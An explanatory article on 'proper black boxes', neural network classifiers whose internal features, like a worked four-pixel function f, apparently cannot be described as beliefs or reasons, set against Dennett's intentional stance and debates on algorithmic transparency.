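# Proper black-box algorithms: models whose internal features cannot be described as beliefs or reasons

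## Neural network features and explanation by beliefs and desires

A proper black box is a machine-learning model that works as intended but whose decisions nobody can explain by attributing beliefs and reasons to it. The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) introduced the notion in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, while arguing about how much transparency people should demand of algorithms that grant loans, screen job applicants or advise judges on sentences. Their example is a network that sorts pictures with dogs in them from pictures without. The notion combines an engineering fact about how such networks arrive at their outputs with a claim from the philosophy of mind about when beliefs and desires explain what something does.

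### From pixels to a verdict

A digital picture is a list of numbers, which an image classifier takes as its input features. In a grey picture, each number gives the brightness of one tiny square, or pixel. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. None of these numbers stands for a leg or for fur. The dog classifier that Günther and Kasirzadeh describe has 1,200 input features, which would suit a grey picture of 30 by 40 pixels.

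A neural network consists of a great many small calculators, or units, which all do much the same sum. Each unit has a weight, positive or negative, for every number it receives, and a constant of its own, the bias. It multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight, adds up the products, adds the bias, and puts out zero if the total is negative. With x for the incoming numbers, w for the weights and b for the bias, the output is

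max(0, w·x + b)

where w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on. The cut-off at zero looks trivial, but a network needs some such non-linear step. A weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without the cut-off a hundred layers of units could do no more than one.

Take a unit that receives three neighbouring pixels in a row, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Let its weights be 2, −3 and 1, and its bias −0.5. If the pixels have the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the sum is

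(2 × 0.9) + (−3 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.4) − 0.5 = 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1

and the unit puts out 1.1. Swap the first two pixels and the sum becomes 0.4 − 2.7 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −2.4, so the output is 0. Because the three weights cancel, an evenly lit patch always gives −0.5, and hence 0, whether it is white, grey or black. A little algebra shows that the output rises above zero exactly when the middle pixel is darker than the average of its neighbours by more than a sixth of the scale, with the left neighbour counting double. That is a clumsy sentence, but it is a sentence, and it describes completely what this unit responds to.

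Real networks have layers of units. The first layer receives pixels, each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for every category. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, illustrate this with a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog. Their network gave "Samoyed" a score of 16, "Papillon" 5.7 and "white wolf" 0.4. The category with the highest score is the network's answer. Engineers call the layers between the pixels and the scores hidden layers. A high-level feature is a number that a unit in a hidden layer computes from many input features, either directly or through earlier units.

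The Samoyed example also shows why a network needs more than one layer. Two Samoyeds in different poses and settings may differ at almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may hardly differ at all. LeCun and colleagues point out that a single weighted sum over raw pixels could not group the two Samoyeds together while excluding the wolf. The network needs intermediate quantities that vary with the kind of animal but stay steady across changes in pose and lighting.

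The weights start out as random numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, and training then corrects them. The training program feeds in a picture that a person has already labelled with the right answer, compares the network's output with that answer, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It finds this direction by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the error.

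Suppose the picture contains a dog, the network's dog score came out too low, and the backward calculation shows that a higher output from the unit above would have raised it. Each weight affects the output in proportion to the pixel it multiplies, so the program might add a tenth of each pixel's value to the matching weight. The weights 2, −3 and 1 become 2.09, −2.98 and 1.04, and the bias, which behaves like a weight on a constant input of 1, goes from −0.5 to −0.4. The same three pixels now give about 1.3 instead of 1.1. The earlier description of the unit is now a little less exact, because the weights no longer add up to zero and the overall brightness of the patch makes a small difference. In 2015 a typical system already had hundreds of millions of weights, and its training repeated this kind of correction over an enormous number of examples.

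So no one decides what a hidden unit responds to. The person who labels the pictures marks each whole picture "dog" or "no dog" and doesn't label the hidden units. Training changes a hidden unit's weights whenever the change reduces the error in the final score, regardless of what the unit then responds to. Good performance on the task doesn't determine what the unit responds to either. Networks that start from different random weights generally end with different weights, but LeCun and colleagues report that large networks nearly always reach solutions of very similar quality.

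For decades, engineers designed classifiers' features by hand, and some textbook examples still use such features. The philosopher Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, introduces machine learning with a system that tells dogs from cats by features such as ears, tail, fur and nose. Somebody chose those inputs for their meaning, so the words for them existed before the model did. When the inputs are pixels, any words for the model's features have to be found after it is trained.

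Some neural network features correspond to things people can recognise. LeCun and colleagues write that units in the first layer typically detect edges at particular places and angles, those in the second detect arrangements of edges, and those in later layers detect parts of familiar objects and then whole objects. Günther and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They say that people can read some high-level features as edges or colour patterns, but often cannot intuitively grasp what a combination of features represents. The two accounts are largely compatible, because LeCun and colleagues are sketching the general trend for a scientific readership and do not count the units that fail to fit it. Experiments are needed to find out how many do not fit.

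### Beliefs, desires and their content

People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, give the example of Sydney, who walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and they call its vocabulary of believing, wanting and intending mentalistic. Zerilli observes that courts, public offices and companies account for their decisions in the same terms, as when a judge passes a lenient sentence because the judge believes that the offender is remorseful and wants to rehabilitate them. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm will often expect the same kind of explanation.

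States such as believing and wanting are called propositional attitudes because each is a subject's attitude toward a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) writes this structure as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude, and P the proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else may doubt or fear the same thing. The content of such a state is what it is about, or how it represents the world. A belief's content determines what would make it true, and a desire's content determines what would satisfy it. Folk psychology explains actions entirely by the content of these states. Sydney's belief helps explain her walk to the fridge only because it is a belief that the fridge contains beer. If she had believed it held only milk, her desire for beer would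 not have explained the walk.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Philosophers have long asked whether explanation by beliefs and desires applies to anything besides people and animals. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) approached this question by considering how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer, and distinguished three strategies, or stances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts the machine's behaviour from its material state and the laws of nature. In principle, an observer could trace the energy of a keystroke through the circuits to the printed reply. Dennett thought this would be enormous and pointless labour, and noted that people mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't respond because it is unplugged.

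Someone taking the design stance predicts what a machine will do from its program, ignoring what the machine is made of and assuming that every part will do its job. The parts may be as large as a routine that generates strategies or as small as a transistor. These predictions hold as long as nothing malfunctions. But even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

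Someone playing chess against the machine can also predict its moves by supposing that it has information about the position of the pieces and has checkmate as its goal, then working out the most rational move. This is the intentional stance, where "intentional" is a philosophical term that means being about something, not "on purpose". Such predictions are precarious, as Dennett admitted. The predictor may be wrong about what information the machine has, play too poorly to find the best move, or run into a flaw in the program. The predictions are still useful. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) remarked that very many moves are legal in a typical position but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so the stance can greatly narrow the options even when it does not identify a single move.

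The choice of stance depends on the task. The same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent during the game, as a designed thing when rewriting the program, and as a physical object when repairing it. In the earlier paper, Dennett set aside whether the computer really has beliefs. Calling them belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots" instead would not change the predictions. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. Many philosophers disagree, and hold that a believer must also have an inner representation with the same content as the belief.

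### The two conditions

On Dennett's account, a system is a believer if its behaviour can be successfully predicted from the intentional stance. *True Believers* requires the behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way, so one or two lucky predictions are not enough.

If reliable prediction were enough, far too many things would count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett shows this with the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern always does. This prediction is useless, because everybody already knew the lectern would not move and chose the belief and desire to fit. The intentional stance must therefore also add predictive power. It adds none for an alarm clock, because anyone can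 tell from the setting when the clock will ring. The chess computer passes this test because its opponent has no other workable way to predict its moves.

Günther and Kasirzadeh rely on both conditions and state the second as a demand for predictive power that the physical and design stances do not supply. Taken literally, this would disqualify everything, including people, because the physical stance can in principle predict whatever happens. The natural repair is to count only predictions that somebody could make in practice. But then whether something counts as a believer could depend on how clever the observer is, which Dennett found intolerable.

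He resolves this with an objection that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict a stockbroker's every movement from the particles alone. They foresee exactly how the broker's fingers will move and vocal cords will vibrate in ordering 500 shares of General Motors. If they see only particles, they miss that countless other movements, by other people on other telephones, would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it for prediction, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires reveals it. On this view, attributing beliefs and desires is justified because it captures a regularity that the lower-level description leaves out, and the effort it saves is an added benefit. The lectern has no such regularity to capture.

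By Dennett's test, a system believes that p if p appears among its beliefs in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. Anyone applying the test therefore needs a p to propose. This is easy for a chess program, because chess already has the vocabulary for propositions such as "the queen is under attack" or "the exchange would lose a rook". A player can use these descriptions without having looked at the program.

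### From a computed number to a belief

The hidden units of an image classifier come with no such vocabulary. The output of 1.1 from the three-pixel unit discussed earlier can be described by saying that the middle pixel is darker than its neighbours, but this falls well short of showing that the network believes it. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding out which concepts are active in a system is not enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition doesn't show whether the system takes it to be true, has it as a goal or merely supposes it for the sake of an inference.

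Chalmers also proposes a wider class of "generalized propositional attitudes", which does not require a mind and would plausibly cover a thermostat that represents a temperature of 60 degrees and aims at 70. The little unit might fit this class more easily than the class of ordinary beliefs. By Dennett's standard, attributing a belief about the middle pixel to the network would still have to help someone predict which pictures it will label as dogs.

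The output of a unit deep inside the network may depend on hundreds of pixels, through layers of weights that training produced only because they lowered the error. An engineer can write down the calculation exactly, but it is unclear whether anyone can also state it as something the system believes.

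## What makes a black box "proper": the definition and the argument

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody can describe the calculations of some networks as beliefs. They are criticizing *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), in which Zerilli and three co-authors propose that people should expect from algorithms the kind of explanation they accept from one another, in terms of beliefs and reasons. The proposal works only if algorithms can be explained this way. Günther and Kasirzadeh agree that some can, such as chess computers that follow explicit logical rules. They call the algorithms that can't be explained this way proper black boxes.

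Günther and Kasirzadeh define a "proper" black box while discussing their dog classifier. The network sorts pictures accurately, so it is not malfunctioning. But there may be "no most predictive interpretation" on which it believes that dogs have four legs, or anything similar. Even if it did have a belief that a sentence could express, people might be unable to attribute that belief to it. A black-box model, meaning one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, is proper if it is in this situation. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that such a model is "ineliminably opaque" and that nobody can give a genuine explanation of it from the intentional stance.

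A proper black box has to work as intended, unlike the system in a case Günther and Kasirzadeh discuss earlier in the same article. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor reported the wrong angle and the automatic stability system pushed the nose down. It is easy to say that this system "believed" the aircraft was climbing. Günther and Kasirzadeh find that attribution insufficient because it leaves out the design flaw, the system's heavy reliance on one sensor. With a proper black box, there is no flaw to find, and the difficulty is naming a belief at all.

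Words such as "belief" and "reason" appear in quotation marks when applied to machines, so the argument does not depend on whether networks are conscious.

### A feature made from four pixels

Günther and Kasirzadeh write the 1,200 input features of their classifier as x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, and suppose that a unit in a hidden layer combines some of them into a high-level feature. Call it f:

f = x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

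Of the 1,200 pixels, only x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₅ affect f, and their exponents determine how much. If x₁ becomes 1 per cent brighter, f rises by about 7 per cent. The same change in x₂ lowers f by about 3 per cent, while in x₄ it raises f by 1 per cent and in x₅ by a third of 1 per cent. Halving x₁ divides f by 128, and halving x₂ multiplies it by 8.

The formula is schematic. An ordinary unit never multiplies one pixel by another, so it cannot compute f. A unit of a different design could, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

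f = exp(7 ln x₁ − 3 ln x₂ + ln x₄ + ⅓ ln x₅)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. The part in brackets is a weighted sum of the pixels' logarithms, with weights 7, −3, 1 and ⅓. Engineers call units of this kind product units. Durbin and Rumelhart proposed them in 1989, according to *A Differentiable Transition Between Additive and Multiplicative Neurons* (2016).

Product units are uncommon in image classifiers. Vision networks mostly add, and represent products only indirectly, through repeated layers of ordinary units (Li, Jaekel and Dellen, *PURe*, 2025). Product units are hard to train, partly because very small inputs can produce extreme outputs. If x₂ were completely black, for example, f would divide by zero. Li and colleagues avoid this by replacing very small inputs with a minimum value that the network learns. They built product units into a standard type of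 classifier and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their 50-layer version classified 81.2 per cent of the test pictures correctly, against 80.6 per cent for a conventional 152-layer network with more than twice as many weights. So some working classifiers have features shaped like f, although these multiply the outputs of earlier units rather than raw pixels.

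An ordinary network can also come close to f. *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss* (2023) includes a lemma stating that a neural network can approximate the product of any two numbers between 0 and 1 to any desired precision, with an upper bound on its size that grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Several such networks in a chain could approximate x₁⁷. A network can also approximate 1/x₂³, as long as x₂ stays above some minimum.

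Günther and Kasirzadeh offer f only as something a network could compute, and none of this shows that training a dog classifier would ever produce it. The formula represents any features a trained network uses that nobody can interpret. An ordinary weighted sum of several hundred pixels, with irregular weights, would work equally well as an example.

### Explaining a verdict with f

Zerilli and colleagues suggested four types of explanation, borrowed from Binns and other researchers, as counterparts to the reasons people give. Günther and Kasirzadeh examine two of them in detail.

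An explanation by input influence lists the factors behind a decision and how strongly each one counted. For a model that predicts car accidents, the factors might be the driver's age, driving experience and number of trips at night. Everybody understands how these relate to accidents, so it is natural to treat the model as believing, for example, that driving at night is dangerous. Attributing this belief to it helps us predict how it will rate the next driver. Suppose instead that f is one of the decisive factors in the dog classifier. The explanation is then that this picture has an f of 1.15, and that a high f counts toward "dog". This may be true, but Günther and Kasirzadeh cannot find a proposition p such that computing a high f amounts to believing that p.

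We can still describe f as high when x₁ is bright and x₂ is dark, provided that x₄ and x₅ are not too dark. This description is no worse than the clumsy sentence about the three-pixel unit in the previous section, but it has no connection with anything a person would cite as a reason for thinking that a picture shows a dog.

A sensitivity-based explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A refused loan applicant might learn, for example, that the bank would have approved the loan if they had earned £5,000 more. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a similar explanation for the dog classifier, that the network would have answered "dog" if pixel x₂ had been blue. The worked example here uses a grey picture, so it darkens x₂ instead.

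Suppose that the network answers "dog" whenever f is above 1. Let x₄ be 0.6 and x₅ be 0.125, whose cube root is 0.5. For a picture A in which x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0.6,

f = 0.9⁷ × (1/0.6³) × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.478 × 4.63 × 0.3 ≈ 0.66

and the network answers "no dog". Picture B is the same in x₂, x₄ and x₅ but has a darker x₁.

| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | f | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | no dog |
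| A with x₂ darkened | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.15 | dog |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.011 | no dog |
| B with x₂ darkened | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.019 | no dog |

In picture A, darkening x₂ changes the network's answer. Someone might conclude that the network believes x₂ makes the difference, but using this belief to predict what happens with picture B would give the wrong result. There, x₂ would have to fall below about 0.13, which is nearly black, before the answer changed. With x₄ and x₅ as they are, darkening x₂ from 0.6 to 0.5 changes the answer only if x₁ lies between about 0.88 and 0.95. If x₁ is darker than that, the answer is "no dog" either way, and if it is brighter, the answer is "dog" either way. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that attributing such a belief to the network does not reliably predict its answers, and so fails Dennett's test.

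By itself, this failure doesn't distinguish the dog classifier from models that are easy to explain. A lender might approve everyone who earns at least £30,000 and has never been bankrupt. A higher income would then change the outcome for an applicant on £28,000 who has never been bankrupt, but not for a former bankrupt on the same salary. It is still reasonable to treat the lender as believing that income matters, because anyone can add "unless the applicant has been bankrupt". In the dog classifier, the exceptions depend on the exact values of three other pixels, and no everyday phrase covers them. The sensitivity example therefore depends on the earlier point that nobody can describe f in terms of ordinary beliefs.

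The network answers "dog" exactly when x₂³ is less than x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅, so someone could also say that it believes this inequality holds whenever the inequality is true. Predictions from this belief never fail. But nobody could attribute the belief without already knowing the formula, and calling the formula a belief then adds nothing, as with the lectern's supposed desire to stay where it is. To exclude such attributions, Günther and Kasirzadeh need Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance add predictive power, as well as his requirement that it predict reliably.

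The other two types of explanation cite similar past cases, or the way the model treats groups of people. Günther and Kasirzadeh say only that the same problem affects both types, but it is easy to see how it affects explanations by similar cases. In later work, Zerilli explains a network's classification of a tumour as malignant by its belief that the tumour looks like others it believes to be malignant. Two pictures that match in x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₅ have the same f, even if the remaining 1,196 pixels show a beach in one and a bookshelf in the other. If f decides the answer, the network will treat the two pictures alike, although no person would say that they look alike. Attributing a belief about how things look to the network would then lead to wrong predictions.

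### The argument in four premises

Günther and Kasirzadeh do not number their premises, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. The intentional stance applies to a system only if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour reliably, and adds to what other workable methods can predict.
2. Some networks that work as intended reach their answers by features like f.
3. It is impossible to put the content of features like f in mentalistic terms.
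4. If it is impossible to put the content of a system's decisive features in mentalistic terms, no attribution of beliefs predicts the system's behaviour.

Therefore, the intentional stance does not apply to those networks, even though they work.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. Premise 1 is Dennett's account of when the intentional stance applies, with "other methods" read as methods we can use in practice, so that people still qualify. A philosopher who thinks that beliefs are inner representations could reject this premise, since on that view a system might have beliefs that are useless for prediction.

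Premise 2, that some working networks decide by such features, is an empirical claim. Günther and Kasirzadeh support it with a remark that people often cannot interpret high-level features, and with an example that assumes f is decisive. For the argument to work, features like f must decide so many answers that a predictor who ignores them will often be wrong. Suppose a dog classifier relied mostly on features that people recognise as ears and muzzles, and f changed its answer in only 2 pictures out of 100. Someone who attributed beliefs about ears and muzzles to the classifier might still predict the other 98 answers. That could easily be reliable enough for Dennett, who never required perfection, since the stance often fails with people who are tired or forgetful. Being a proper black box may therefore be a matter of degree.

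Günther and Kasirzadeh state the claim in premise 3 with varying strength. They first write that it is hard to put the content of f into the terms of folk psychology, then that people do not know how to do it, and later that people have no access to the reasons of such a model. The first two claims are compatible with someone finding a way to do it later. The example of f does not settle which claim is right. Its formula is fully explicit, but Günther and Kasirzadeh made it up, so there are no pictures on which anyone could test what a high value of f correlates with. In a real network, researchers could look for such a pattern.

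Premise 4 links the network's internal features to the beliefs an observer attributes to it. Günther and Kasirzadeh reason that someone who does not know a belief's content can neither describe nor attribute the belief, and so cannot use it for prediction. This is correct for a belief whose content would have to be that of f, but it does not obviously rule out beliefs that correspond to no single feature. Zerilli recommends attributing to a network whatever beliefs would make sense for a person doing the same task, which an observer could do without knowing anything about f. Premise 4 is therefore the most contestable of the four, because it rules out such attributions before anyone has tried them.

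### Three readings of "proper"

Günther and Kasirzadeh do not make clear whether a proper black box has reasons that people cannot discover or has no reasons at all. Some of their sentences support the first view, some support the second, and a few suggest that the problem may be temporary.

On the no-content reading, no belief attribution fits the model. This is the natural way to take the remark that there may be no most predictive interpretation. If no set of beliefs predicts what the network does, then by Dennett's standard it has no beliefs. Premise 3 would have to mean that features like f have no content that any mentalistic sentence could express, even one nobody has thought of. Premise 4 would have to exclude every belief attribution that anyone could ever make. If both were true, they would yield the very strong conclusion that the model has no reasons for any future method to find.

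That conclusion is hard to establish, because an interpretation may exist even if a long search has failed to find it. Showing that no single interpretation is the most predictive isn't enough either. Dennett allows that two rival interpretations of a person may be about equally good, and better than any others. He thinks there may then be no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has, but he doesn't infer that the person has none. To support the no-content reading, Günther and Kasirzadeh would have to show that every interpretation of the network predicts badly. The reading also conflicts with their objection that approximate explanations may not be faithful to the model's genuine reasons, since a model without reasons has none for an explanation to misreport.

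On the no-access reading, the model may have beliefs or reasons, but people cannot know their content. Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest this reading when they consider a network that does have a belief with a propositional form, and when they write that people lack "epistemic access" to a model's reasons. Premise 3 is then a claim about what people can find out. Premise 4 requires only that people cannot predict a system from beliefs they cannot state, which is much easier to accept than the corresponding claim on the no-content reading. The conclusion is also weaker, because the model may still have reasons even though people cannot explain its answers by them.

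On Dennett's account, this premise does not imply that the intentional stance fails to apply. He holds that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about whether it would succeed are "perfectly objective". His Martians overlook the stockbroker's beliefs, but the stockbroker still has them. Suppose some set of beliefs would predict the dog classifier's behavior very well but is too complicated for any human to find. By Dennett's standard, the network has those beliefs and the stance applies to it, even though people cannot use it. If Günther and Kasirzadeh want hidden beliefs that would not help even an ideal predictor, they need a different theory of belief, and they could no longer use premise 1.

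The present-tools reading is the most modest. On this reading, nobody can give such an explanation with today's methods, though later methods may supply it. Günther and Kasirzadeh come close to saying this near the end of their argument, where they describe explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining what models do, as being in its infancy and discuss what to do while waiting for something better. Premise 3 then means that nobody can yet describe the content of features like f in mentalistic terms, and premise 4 covers only the belief attributions that people can make now. Researchers can check both claims by trying to interpret a given network. If they worked out what its features represent, the claims would no longer hold for that network, and it would stop being a proper black box, even though it had been one before and its weights had not changed.

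Günther and Kasirzadeh's phrase "ineliminably opaque" does not commit them to the view that no explanation in terms of reasons will ever be available. They take it from *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), where Creel uses it for opacity that people cannot remove completely. Creel thinks that partial transparency is often still possible. Taken on its own, the phrase seems to exclude the present-tools reading, because opacity that a better method could remove is not ineliminable.

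The no-access reading fits the article as a whole best, because most of the article's discussion of proper black boxes concerns missing access. On Dennett's account, however, this reading doesn't support the article's conclusion that the intentional stance does not apply to such models. That conclusion would require the no-content reading. The present-tools reading is enough for the practical conclusion that people should demand explanations of how an algorithm is designed when explanations by its reasons are unavailable, because a bank that has to explain a refusal this week cannot cite a reason that researchers may discover in ten years.

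## How a proper black box differs from a model that is only complex

A skilled engineer with full access to a proper black box would still have no beliefs to attribute to it. People also call a model a black box when a bank fails to explain a refusal because it keeps the model secret, because the applicant knows no statistics, or because the model contains more numbers than anybody could work through. These obstacles don't make the model a proper black box, since disclosure, teaching or patience could remove them.

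### Secrecy, expertise and choice

Creel is concerned with systems that baffle even the skilled people who build and use them. Proper black boxes, if there are any, are among these. Creel leaves aside opacity that arises because companies and governments withhold information or because users lack training. Engineers could publish every weight of the dog classifier, and a reader who knows some algebra could then calculate the feature f for any picture, but f would still not be something the network believes.

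In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) argues that a system's opacity is always relative to a particular person. To use a system that assesses loan risks, a bank teller needs to know what to type into each field and which output to pass on, while an engineer who has to improve the system needs to know about its parameters or high-level features. The same system can therefore be clear enough for the teller but opaque to the engineer. Whether a model is a proper black box doesn't vary from person to person. On the no-content reading, no belief fits the model, regardless of who examines it. The no-access and present-tools readings do depend on what people can know, but the first concerns people in general and the second concerns the best methods of the day, rather than what any one person has learned.

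Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, denies that any software is wholly inscrutable. An advertising company may find it hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but it knows what its system is for, measures how often people click, and pays for the system's upkeep because the results are profitable. Kroll argues that anyone who deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose, and therefore has reasons that others can examine. If the people affected can't see those reasons, Kroll blames the company's power, not the complexity of the mathematics.

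This argument is mostly about the design stance, which concerns a system's goals, construction and results. Günther and Kasirzadeh agree that people can explain proper black boxes at that level. But Kroll's point about choice bears on their phrase "ineliminably opaque". Engineers who feed a classifier raw pixels, when they could have used ears, tails and noses, have chosen a model whose features have no names. They could have avoided the problem at the start, but that doesn't mean anyone can find beliefs in the finished model.

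### Size and interaction

That leaves the difficulty of the calculation itself. Zerilli distinguishes three grades of access to a system. A system is tractable if it consists of definite calculations that somebody could in principle carry out, which Zerilli thinks is true of every technical system. It is intelligible if people can also inspect its workings one part at a time, and fathomable if one person can grasp the whole model at once and work through a prediction in reasonable time. Zerilli ranks familiar systems as follows.

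| System | Tractable | Intelligible | Fathomable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear regression | yes | yes | yes |
| Extended regressions, long rule lists, boosted decision trees, random forests | yes | yes | no |
| Convolutional networks, support vector machines, humans | yes | no | no |

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and a random forest combines the votes of many such trees. Convolutional networks are standard image classifiers, and support vector machines are an older method that can draw curved boundaries between categories.

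Zerilli counts linear systems as intelligible and nonlinear ones as unintelligible. Suppose a weighted sum of 1,200 pixels gives x₂ a weight of 3. Brightening x₂ by 0.1 then adds 0.3 to the total, whatever the other pixels are, so a patient reader can learn what each weight does by taking them one at a time. This doesn't work for f, where the effect of darkening x₂ depends on x₁, as pictures A and B showed. In a network with millions of such interactions, a reader can learn very little from a list of the weights about what any one of them contributes.

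But non-linearity alone can't explain why a model is hard to understand. Decision trees are non-linear too, since the effect of one answer depends on the others, and Zerilli counts even large collections of them as intelligible. The lender's rule about income and bankruptcy and the function f are both non-linear, yet the rule is easy to follow and a person with a pocket calculator could work out f in a minute. Interactions become too hard to follow when there are a great many of them, which makes size and non-linearity hard to separate in practice.

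The bottom row of Zerilli's table is "humans". Nobody can follow the workings of a brain step by step, yet people are the clearest case of something whose behaviour we explain by beliefs and desires. By contrast, f is easy to calculate, but no belief corresponds to the calculation. We therefore cannot tell from a system's grade of access alone whether it is a proper black box.

### What a system computes, and why

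Zerilli links the bottom row to an older distinction. The vision scientist Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, held that some problems have a Type 1 theory, which states what a system computes and why, but not the steps it takes. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, has such a theory. Mathematicians can define it completely without mentioning the fast procedure computers use to calculate it or the optical equipment that does the same with light.

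Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory, where many processes act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description". Marr suggested protein folding as a possible example. At each stage of folding, only a few of the possible interactions within the chain are decisive, and these differ from stage to stage. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out, so it will go wrong at the stages where those interactions matter.

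Marr allowed for a spectrum between the two types. He also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't show there is none. A large, clumsy program may solve a problem that has a simple theory, but the many small decisions that went into writing the program may obscure that theory. The same caution applies to trained networks, which Zerilli treats as Type 2 systems. Zerilli recounts that researchers in the 1980s largely accepted that their networks had no tidy theory. They turned to experiments instead, interfering with parts of a network to see what would happen or sorting its patterns of activity into clusters.

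Proper black boxes are different from Type 2 systems. The Fourier transform has a very clean theory, which involves no beliefs. Medical diagnosis may be too complicated for anything but a Type 2 theory, yet we can still say that a doctor ordered an X-ray because she believed the patient had pneumonia.

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel divides transparency differently, according to what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with specific hardware and data.

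Creel's examples show that people can lack one of these while having another. Climate models accumulate local repairs that keep the software working but have no basis in theory, so the algorithm on paper may differ slightly from the one that runs. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, compared two standard software packages and found coding errors that their colleagues had not known about, although everyone knew what the packages were meant to calculate. When cosmic rays flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, understanding both the algorithm and the code perfectly won't reveal the fault.

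An engineer who has the weights of a trained image classifier can trace how every unit responds to a given picture. Creel counts this, at least for smaller networks, as knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. The engineer can also record the hardware and the data. But the classifier still lacks functional transparency, because the trace doesn't show why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributed. The same is true of Günther and Kasirzadeh's dog classifier.

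However, restoring transparency might not supply any beliefs. Suppose a model consists only of the rule "answer 'dog' when f is above 1". Anyone who has read the rule knows the algorithm, and can have the other two kinds of transparency as well. People can follow this model from input to output, so it isn't a black box of any kind. But f, like the features of a proper black box, corresponds to no everyday belief, and none of Creel's three kinds of transparency would make up for that.

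Philosophers of science also separate how a network learns from what it has learned. Engineers know the rule by which training corrects each weight, but they can't tell from the rule which patterns in the data the finished network relies on. Conversely, physicists can find out what a network has learned without studying its training. They can remove the information about a particle's mass from their data and see whether the network still distinguishes one kind of collision from another. If it no longer can, it was relying on the mass. The puzzle of the proper black box is about what a network has learned, and a correct answer need not mention beliefs, since it might simply be "f".

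### Simple or complex, describable or not

These distinctions are a reason to treat complexity and describability as separate questions. Here, a model is simple if a person can work through its calculation in reasonable time, and describable if people can state beliefs that reliably predict its answers. A model can be both, neither, or only one of the two.

| | Describable by beliefs | Not describable by beliefs |
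|---|---|---|
| Simple | An accident model with three familiar factors | A model that consists of f alone |
| Complex | A chess program | A dog classifier that mostly decides by features like f |

The accident model might just add up points for its three factors. A strict follower of Dennett may object that the point values predict the model's ratings as well as the belief that night driving is dangerous, so attributing that belief to the model adds nothing, as with an alarm clock. The objection is fair for anyone who has the point values, but a driver who hasn't seen them can still use the belief, and Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that attributing beliefs makes sense for some transparent models. This cell of the table is the safest if "describable" means only that the content is easy to state, but the least safe if beliefs must also add predictive power.

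An opponent who can't calculate what a chess program will do can still predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing. This prediction also works for the strongest current programs, which use neural networks to evaluate positions, unlike the logic-based programs that Günther and Kasirzadeh have in mind. So a system can be describable as a whole even if it contains features that nobody can put into words.

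Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, gives a more general reason why complexity need not prevent understanding. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a board and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. People can understand why without following each coin's path or knowing whether the model ran on a computer or a chessboard. Sullivan argues that understanding is limited by a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents, not by the model's complexity as such. She is asking how models help us understand the world, not whether they have reasons, but her example shows that people can correctly describe what a process does while ignoring most of its steps.

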